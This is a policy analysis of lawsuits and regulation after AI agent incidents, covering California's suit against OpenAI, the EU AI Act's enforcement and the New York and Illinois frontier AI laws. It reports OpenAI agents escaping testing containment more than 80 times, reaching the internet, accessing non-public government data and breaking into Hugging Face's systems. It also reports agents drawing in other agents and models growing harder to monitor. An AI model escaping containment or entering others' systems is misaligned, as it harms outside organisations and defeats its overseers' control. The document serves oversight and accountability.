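State attorneys general can demand a company's records without its invitation and without an AI statute. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). His office subpoenaed documents under the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026).

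Other states joined a coalition that demanded more transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July, whereas OpenAI says the main model was an internal prototype, so the coalition's members may have needed more information from the company.

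California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. The Vanguard USA reports that he served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, although IBTimes UK dates it to October. On 16 November he filed a complaint in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the top of the organisation, and OpenAI Group, its business. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

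California's complaint contains two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

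The state's other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. California Attorney General Rob Bonta argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

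A developer that had published nothing about safety could face the same nuisance claim if its agents attacked other companies. The accusation of misleading statements, however, depends on what OpenAI promised, so it gives developers another reason to make vague promises.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The breaches at other developers support his point that the problem is common, but they are a weaker defence against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls, because that charge concerns only what OpenAI said and knew.

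### The statements that California calls misleading

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent real-world damage, and conducted experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction does not identify the policies.

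OpenAI's technical report helps the state's case on oversight, because the company acknowledges in it that its checks on agents' reasoning had focused on coding work rather than research. But OpenAI can reply that its security software was monitoring the research systems and raised three alerts. The outcome may depend on exactly what the company promised, because it was monitoring its research systems but not every agent's reasoning.

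The claim about sandboxes is harder to judge. If a sandbox fails because of an unknown flaw, that does not prove the company was wrong to call it secure a year earlier. That description would be much harder to defend after 26 May, when agents had reached the internet and an internal team had seen it, or after the compromise of 5 July. A court would therefore need to know when OpenAI made each statement and what the people who approved it knew at the time.

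The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI attributes it to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents in. The state has the better argument about the general danger, especially after 5 July, because OpenAI's agents had been trying to escape since May and had succeeded more than once. But OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted the particular flaw the agents used in July.

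OpenAI did deliberately remove safeguards from its models during testing, as alleged, but testing a model's full abilities requires removing them, and regulators want developers to run such tests. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI removed the safeguards without adequate containment.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the state about more than 80 occasions during testing when its agents escaped its control. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that they are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also includes incidents involving outside systems, such as access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

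It isn't clear how bad this number is, because OpenAI has not published its definition of losing control, the period the count covers or the number of tests it ran. A developer that never looked for such events would report none, so a high count could reflect careful monitoring as well as poor containment.

How OpenAI found the 80 events would be more informative than the total. After the intrusion, the company searched millions of past training and test runs for misconduct. If this search found most of the events, OpenAI's monitoring had missed them when they happened. If staff knew about most of them at the time, the monitoring was working, but the company kept testing despite a long series of warnings.

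The state alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide these details and instead answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have lawful objections, for example that a request is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. A judge can now decide which are valid.

### What a court could order

California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, or $5,000 per violation in total. The overall penalty would depend far more on how a court counted violations than on the $2,500 rate. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million customers who had seen a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion.

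The state also wants OpenAI to restore money or property it acquired through unfair competition and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It may be hard to show which profits came from unsafe testing, since the main model in the intrusion was never a product.

An injunction could have the largest effect on OpenAI's controls. It would require the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI says it is already building both, but it could abandon its plan at any time. A court order would make the controls enforceable from outside the company, because OpenAI would need the court's permission to drop them and could be punished for ignoring them.

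This would work only if the order were specific. An order to maintain "adequate monitoring" would have the same weakness as a vague safety framework. OpenAI already aims to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools, and it has a 30-minute limit for deciding whether an alert is false. A court could order OpenAI to meet both standards and keep records that show whether staff comply.

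### Whether the suit uses SB 53

The state appears not to have brought a separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, neither of which is part of SB 53. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and the penalty of $2,500 per violation differs from SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

The unfair competition claim could still rest partly on SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices and prosecutors can use it against a company that has broken another statute. Neither the caption nor the press accounts of the suit show whether the state makes this argument.

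If the state left out SB 53, California's AI safety law, altogether, a likely reason is that the law fits this incident badly. Nobody has claimed that the intrusion killed anyone or caused a billion dollars of damage, and OpenAI did not release the prototype. An AI developer's agents can therefore attack another company for more than two days without clearly triggering the law's provisions on incidents and releases.

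The state may have a more promising claim under SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, because a framework must cover risks from internal use. If OpenAI's framework required stronger containment for the prototype, the company may have broken the law even though the damage was limited. But the state would need to know how OpenAI had rated the prototype, and breaking an internal policy outside the framework would not be enough. Prosecutors may have chosen the older laws because they could use them without first establishing what the framework required.

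Omitting SB 53 from the complaint would not mean the state thinks OpenAI complied with it. The attorney general could ask to amend the complaint after seeing more records, or bring a separate case.

If the state uses SB 53 within its unfair competition claim, a court may have to decide whether the wording of a safety framework required particular controls. A ruling would give every large developer some guidance on how strictly it must follow its own framework. The state could also seek an injunction through the unfair competition claim, and an injunction may well matter more than SB 53's penalty.

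### The 2025 agreement with the attorney general

California already had some power over OpenAI's internal controls. When the company reorganised its ownership in 2025, it needed clearance from the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charities. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a POLITICO report, says that Bonta signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

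The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can require safeguards and halt a model's release. On paper, it is an enforceable control both internally, because it is outside the team that wants to launch, and externally, because the state can hold OpenAI to the agreement that protects the committee's role. That makes it more secure than a promise in a framework, which OpenAI can rewrite by itself.

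The agreement may have been of little use in July. A power to halt releases doesn't restrain a prototype the company never planned to release. A duty to review each model would help only if it covered research prototypes and the committee examined the conditions under which they were tested. OpenAI says its established safety governance processes, which include this committee, have reviewed its fixes. It doesn't say whether the committee knew about the events of May and June or reviewed the prototype before the tests.

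Neither claim in the suit is for breach of the 2025 agreement. The state could still use the agreement as evidence of what OpenAI promised. It has also named the Foundation as a defendant, which should make it easier to obtain the committee's records. But if the agreement only required OpenAI to have a committee that carried out reviews, the company may have complied while its containment was failing.

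In May, before the intrusion, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged Bonta to revisit the agreement (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition said the trial in Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman was revealing new evidence about possible governance failures. It wants stricter terms for OpenAI, so its reading of the evidence is not neutral. But the episode shows that a lawsuit can reveal information about a company's governance that was not public when the state approved the agreement.

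### Records that discovery could bring out

If the case survives OpenAI's early objections, it will move to discovery, where each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. A judge can penalise a party that refuses without good reason. Discovery could therefore provide evidence which OpenAI has not published and which METR and Redwood were not allowed to investigate.

| Record | What it could show |
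|---|---|
| Messages and incident ticket from 27 June | Who advised that the test could continue, under what rule, and whether they could have stopped it |
| Approval to resume testing on 7 July | Whether anyone outside the testing team had checked the fixes |
| List of the 80 or more losses of control | When each one happened, how staff discovered it and what they changed |
| Risk rating of the research prototype | Whether OpenAI's own framework required stronger safeguards |
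| Minutes of the Safety and Security Committee | When its members learned of the earlier incidents and what they ordered |
| Drafts of public statements about testing | Whether staff had warned that the assurances were wrong |
| Alert logs since August | Whether staff pause work within the new time limit |

The approval to resume testing on 7 July may be the most revealing of these, because OpenAI knew by then that an attacker had controlled the shared service. The record of that decision could show whether anyone was able to delay work that the company wanted to continue. If a security officer demanded proof that the fixes worked, OpenAI had a real control, even though the officer made a mistake, but there was no control at that point if the testing team restarted its own tests.

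Sworn testimony could provide information missing from the documents. A lawyer could ask the person on call on 27 June what would have happened if he had tried to stop the test. He might say that he could have stopped it with one command, or that he would have needed approval from someone who was asleep. Either answer would reveal more about the control than OpenAI's written procedure does.

The state could also ask for the private reports that METR and Redwood gave OpenAI. One included more than 100 unedited excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

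OpenAI will be able to withhold some material. In its technical report, it describes outside lawyers, and experts such as CrowdStrike that it retained to assist them, as key partners in its response. Analysis prepared for a company's lawyers is often privileged, so the frankest account of what went wrong may stay secret. Privilege does not normally cover ordinary operating records like alert logs, but OpenAI can ask the judge to let the state see those records without making them public.

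Discovery is also a limited way to assess the whole industry, because it begins after something has gone wrong and covers only the company in court. It won't show whether Anthropic's or Google's controls are any better. It may also discourage candour. Much of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report, and other developers' lawyers may conclude that a shorter report would have been safer. Mandatory incident reports with prescribed contents would reduce this problem, because a company could not protect itself by publishing less.

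Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times. An employee who remembers the discussions of 27 June could help the state long before OpenAI hands over its files. The files may never become public, since many civil cases settle. California could then win a detailed order on monitoring and containment while the records that explain why OpenAI needed it stay sealed.

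## The EU AI Act and the first requests for information

The European Commission can demand many of the records that California is seeking from OpenAI, without needing an accident or a lawsuit first. The EU AI Act is the most developed regime for regulating frontier AI developers before harm occurs. Its duties have applied to them since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and had sent two rounds of questions by early December. The answers could help show whether a company's controls work, but only if the AI Office asks for the right records and checks them.

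### Duties under the Act

The Act calls developers "providers". *Article 53*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The AI Office can ask for this documentation at any time. Providers must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the technical documentation or inform these businesses unless the model poses a systemic risk.

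Of these documents, only the training-data summary must be public. California's SB 53 relies much more on publication, so outsiders get less information under the European regime, although the regulator gets more.

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights, and could spread widely as other businesses build on the model. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins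 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document their attempts to make the models misbehave. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using the models. They must track serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. A company that did all this would have records of its controls in operation as well as a written policy.

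### The company's own framework as the starting point

Article 55 does not specify which tests are sufficient or who in the company may stop a launch. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of this detail. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

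The Code's safety and security chapter builds on frameworks that companies were already writing. Each signatory must adopt a framework in which it sets risk tiers, states what it will do when a model reaches one, and assigns responsibility for managing the risk. It must then implement the framework and give the AI Office records that help the Office check whether it has done so.

| Record | What a signatory does with it | What it can show |
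|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Sends it unredacted within five business days of adopting or updating it | Written rule and some of the design |
| Framework assessment | Checks at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether staff followed it, listing any departures | Operation, on the company's own account |
| Model report | Normally sends it by the time of release, with the reasons for going ahead and any outside evaluators' reports | Design and operation for one model |
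| Serious incident report | Sends a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Failures that the company noticed |
| Records of tests and safeguards | Keeps them for at least ten years and supplies them on request | Operation |

The AI Office receives information that watchdogs in California lack. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet the Code, so the model reports it sends to the office should contain the risk levels that the Midas Project could not find. If a report gives no level for loss of control, the AI Office can ask OpenAI whether it assessed that risk.

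The Act also gives companies less reason than SB 53 does to write vague frameworks. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object to a weak framework even if the company follows it fully. But the company still proposes the thresholds, and the Act sets no figure for acceptable risk, so either side would find it difficult to win a dispute over whether a threshold is too high.

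Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the Code. A signature is weak evidence of a company's controls, since xAI did worse than Meta in the AI Safety Index.

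### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. The maximum fine at every step is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Step | What the Commission can do | What exposes the provider to a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance | Failing to comply, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
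| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it | Failing to give access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to correct a problem or restrict the model's availability | Failing to carry out the measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | Penalise any of these failures, or a breach of the underlying duties | – |

For a provider with turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, far above SB 53's maximum per violation. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for providers with turnover below €500 million.

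Article 101 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets the same maximum fine for obstructing an investigation as for the breach under investigation. Refusing to answer in order to hide a serious breach therefore does not lower the maximum fine. For giving authorities false information about AI systems (products such as chatbots, rather than the models behind them), the Act caps fines at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

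These are maximums, and the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. A small omission in an otherwise honest reply would presumably lead to a much smaller fine. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether signing the Code raises or lowers the fine for breaking those commitments.

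The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it sends a request for information, according to Better Regulation's copy of Article 91. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the Commission to order interim measures in urgent cases before it has opened formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market if the Commission has initial evidence of a breach and sees a risk of serious damage.

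Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information it sends as part of an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, or longer if the case is before the court.

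The Commission can also make a company's own commitments binding. For example, OpenAI could offer to keep its new 30-minute rule for alerts. If the Commission accepted the offer in a formal decision, OpenAI could no longer drop the rule at will, and breaking it could lead the Commission to reopen the case. This would turn an internal procedure into an externally enforceable control, much as California's proposed injunction would.

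### Access like an employee's

The Act differs most clearly from California's law in giving the Commission the power to evaluate models. The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows the Commission to ask for the model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host it, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Giving evaluators a specially prepared, safer version of the model would presumably count as failing to give access.

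An evaluator with this access could re-perform some controls, such as a hold on new accounts until monitoring is running. The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging of its evaluators' activity. This stops the company from learning which tests to prepare for, but an evaluator who wants to check the monitoring would have to leave the logging on.

Model tests are less useful for controls that depend on people. They can show that a filter blocks dangerous requests or that a model can get out of its sandbox, but not whether the person on call at OpenAI on 27 June had the authority to stop the cyber test. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can interview company staff during investigations. But Mondaq ties interviews and inspections of premises to the AI Office's powers over AI systems. If that is right,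 investigators could interview the people who run ChatGPT but might have to send written questions to the team testing a research prototype.

Finding independent experts may also be difficult. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but many of the people who know how to investigate a frontier developer, including those at METR and Redwood Research, have recently worked with one. The Commission can keep a standing list of experts or draw on its scientific panel, and it can appoint members of the panel directly.

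### The August requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he is well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone out.

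The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models but didn't name those developers. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or other AI systems, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a Euractiv interview. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

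The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These requests were for the summaries and for an account of how the companies comply with copyright law. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year by then. It is one of the easiest duties to check, because anyone can see whether a summary has been published, but these companies had ignored it while the AI Office had no power to punish them.

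A published summary can still be uninformative. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a framework for judging the quality of these summaries, including whether they are clear and comprehensive. Even a clear summary may not match the data the company used.

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have led some providers to think that answering was optional. Mondaq explains that companies do not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, although they can be fined for a false answer. Under Article 101, however, providers of general-purpose models can be liable for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

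### The November questions

By November all the companies asked about safety had replied, and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced this to Portuguese journalists on 9 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

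Virkkunen's November account suggests that the detailed questions about these incidents came after the first requests, although some earlier reports had linked the two. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, said the AI Office had asked about the incidents because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But the statement it quotes from Virkkunen is less specific than her November account and describes requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, which matches the August letters.

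DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the AI Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had since changed their practices. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The questions in both rounds cover more than written rules, but a written answer would usually need supporting records to show that a control works.

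| Question | What a written answer offers | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| How do you prevent theft of the model? (August) | A description of the design | Access logs and results of attempted break-ins |
| What access do outside evaluators get? (August) | A description of the arrangements | Contracts, test dates and the evaluators' unedited reports |
| What did you do about their recommendations? (August) | A claim about operation | Dated fixes and a fresh test of each one |
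| How do you monitor released models? (August) | A description of the design | Alerts, response times and closed accounts |
| How many incidents occurred, and where? (November) | A count of the failures the company knows about | Alert logs and a note of how staff discovered each incident |
| What have you changed since? (November) | A claim about consequences | Old and new procedures, with the date of each change |

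The question about evaluators' recommendations is probably the most useful. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches that OpenAI made after their pilot review. The AI Office could ask for records of these patches, then test a few of them under its power to evaluate models.

An auditor would class the replies only as inquiry, but they are more reliable than answers to the AI Safety Index's survey, because a company that misleads the AI Office in reply to a formal request risks a fine of 3% of its turnover. The AI Office can also compare the replies with what companies have told other governments. If OpenAI gives the AI Office a much lower number than the 80 or more losses of control it reported to California, OpenAI will have to explain whether the definitions differ or one of the lists is incomplete.

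Threatening fines for false answers doesn't help much when the company doesn't know the true answer. Virkkunen said that developers sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. A company with poor monitoring could therefore meet every deadline and still report its incidents late, or not at all.

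The reporting system did produce some reports. In July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Foo (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the companies reported these incidents once they knew about them, but much weaker evidence of how many others they had missed.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The answer may determine whether the AI Office can examine the controls that failed in July.

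The companies' best argument comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face intrusion to an unreleased prototype, which may fall under this exclusion.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 explicitly covers systemic risks from a model's development. It also states in a set of questions and answers that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models, so a prototype might share the legal status of the product it later becomes. And OpenAI did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the intrusion. These points make a reasonable case for covering Sol and prototypes that become products, but a weaker one for a prototype that never reaches the market.

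In early July, before the incidents became public, Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies contested whether the rules apply before a model's launch, while the Commission planned to assess the most advanced models before they reached the EU market. OpenAI and Anthropic had preferred to have their models evaluated by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's evaluations may well be as rigorous as the AI Office's, but it has no regulatory power, so it can't compel a company to act on the results.

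If the companies are right, the Commission's authority begins too late to prevent a repeat of July. A developer could run its most capable model internally for months with the product safeguards switched off, and the AI Office would have no clear right to test the containment. The November question about effects in Europe may also matter, because Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks "at Union level". An incident that damaged a European government's systems would give the Commission a stronger case than one confined to American servers.

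### Self-declaration and the AI Office's capacity

In November, the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the EU's heads of government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims, such as those about computing use and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

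The complaint is more accurate about practice so far than about the law. A provider assesses its own model, writes its own model report and decides whether an event is a serious incident, and the AI Office starts from those documents. But the Commission already has the legal power to check them from inside the provider and has had detailed rules for doing so since August, though it may not have enough staff.

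Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit and that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These small differences probably come from counting at different times.

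McNeil also describes an expansion of 38 people as if it were already happening. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Around 40 specialists could probably examine a few companies closely but could not routinely audit all of them. Even METR and Redwood's six-day visit to OpenAI covered only part of one incident. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

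To help the AI Office, the Commission appointed Professor Abate, an expert on the verification and control of AI-enabled systems, as its lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A tip from an employee could save the AI Office's small team a great deal of work by identifying which records to request.

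The Commission prefers dialogue partly because of these limits. An official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Talking to companies takes few resources and may encourage them to report problems early, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July. It also reduces the risk of a political fight. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

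Dialogue had produced limited results before August. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March an AI Office official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the compulsory training-data summary. Once the AI Office could send formal requests, it got replies about safety from every company it asked. This suggests that legal compulsion made a difference, although the July intrusion had also made not replying more embarrassing, and a company can reply without disclosing much.

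Companies in dialogue with the Commission can also avoid formal requests for information. Virkkunen said that the August requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. If those providers described their controls incorrectly in informal talks, the Commission may have less scope to fine them than if they had made the same errors in a formal reply. The Commission would do better to ask even cooperative companies to confirm the important facts under Article 91.

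### Enforcement by December 2026

As of 2 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation of a general-purpose model under Article 92, a finding that a provider broke the Act, or a fine. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could also open investigations.

Four months without a penalty is weak evidence that enforcement has failed. The AI Office received its first replies only recently, the companies have a right to be heard, and the Commission may not announce an evaluation when it begins. The replies may also have been good. But the Commission had apparently not yet done anything in public that would be difficult for a developer with only a written framework. Such a developer could have answered the August questions by sending its policies and describing its procedures.

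A single evaluation would be a harder test of the system than another round of questions. It would show whether the companies accept the Commission's authority over models in testing, and whether 40 people can find a weakness that the provider left out of its report. Before the powers took effect, SaferAI and other groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet expected the first three to six months, which end by early February 2027, to set the tone for years.

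## Developer registers and independent audits in New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Office has broad powers to inspect developers but only about 40 specialists to use them. Illinois will instead require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. New York requires developers to register with the state but does not require an audit.

A register records who a developer is and what it declares about itself, while an audit tests whether the developer does what it has promised. The two are easy to confuse because both produce an official document about the company. A developer whose staff ignore its safety framework could complete a registration form truthfully, but it should fail a competent audit.

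### What developers file in New York

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's SB 53 more closely, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

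Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with this office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its owners and three people the office can contact. A private company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and often will have none. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially. They also share the office's running costs.

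None of these items concerns thresholds, tests or safeguards. The office can penalise a developer, after a hearing, for filing false information or not filing. According to AI Law Wiki, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of any company the duty covers.

It isn't clear when developers must first file. Some accounts put the start in November 2026, but Davis Polk gives 1 January 2027, when the rest of the Act takes effect. The sentence in the Act that creates the duty contains no date.

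The register should still be useful because it gives the office a named person to question and a list of companies that ought to have published a framework. But developers largely put themselves on the list, since the state cannot easily see how much computing power a company has used for training.

The office may also be able to require more information, because the Act says each statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and then lists the items above. The office could ask who can stop a launch and whom that person reports to, and a false answer would then be punishable. A developer might object to such questions because every item on the list concerns its identity. The office would also have a weak case for turning the form into an audit, because legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from an earlier draft.

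### The two states' timetables

From January 2027, large developers in New York must also publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten topics, while California's SB 53 requires a description of how the developer approaches them. If a developer wrote one vague sentence about internal governance, New York's attorney general would have a stronger case than California's for calling the framework inadequate.

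New York also gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. But New York uses California's narrow definition of an incident, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. The Act also has no section protecting whistleblowers.

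Illinois was the third state to pass such a law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its law follows the same template. The dates in the table below come from the two statutes where the statutes specify them. Where the Illinois Act gives no date for a duty, the table uses an assumed date of January 2027, when the Act's first dated duty begins.

| Duty | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
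|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | November 2026 or January 2027, renewed every two years | 1 January 2027, renewed every year |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Publish and follow a framework | January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
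| State's first yearly report on incidents | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The same |

The disclosure statement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is nearly identical to New York's. Developers file it with the state's emergency management agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed. From 2028, anyone will be able to use this list to check whether each company has published a framework and, in time, an audit report.

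Illinois's ban on false statements takes effect a year before its framework requirement, but the ban may still matter in 2027. The Act defines a framework only as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer that lied about following the framework it had published for California could apparently break Illinois law as well. As in California, an honest and reasonable mistake is a defence.

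### What the Illinois auditor must examine

The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for the report. A developer that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might not publish anything from the audit until well into 2029.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and summaries of internal-use risk. In the report, the auditor must also explain any material deviations, recommend improvements and provide "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out these duties.

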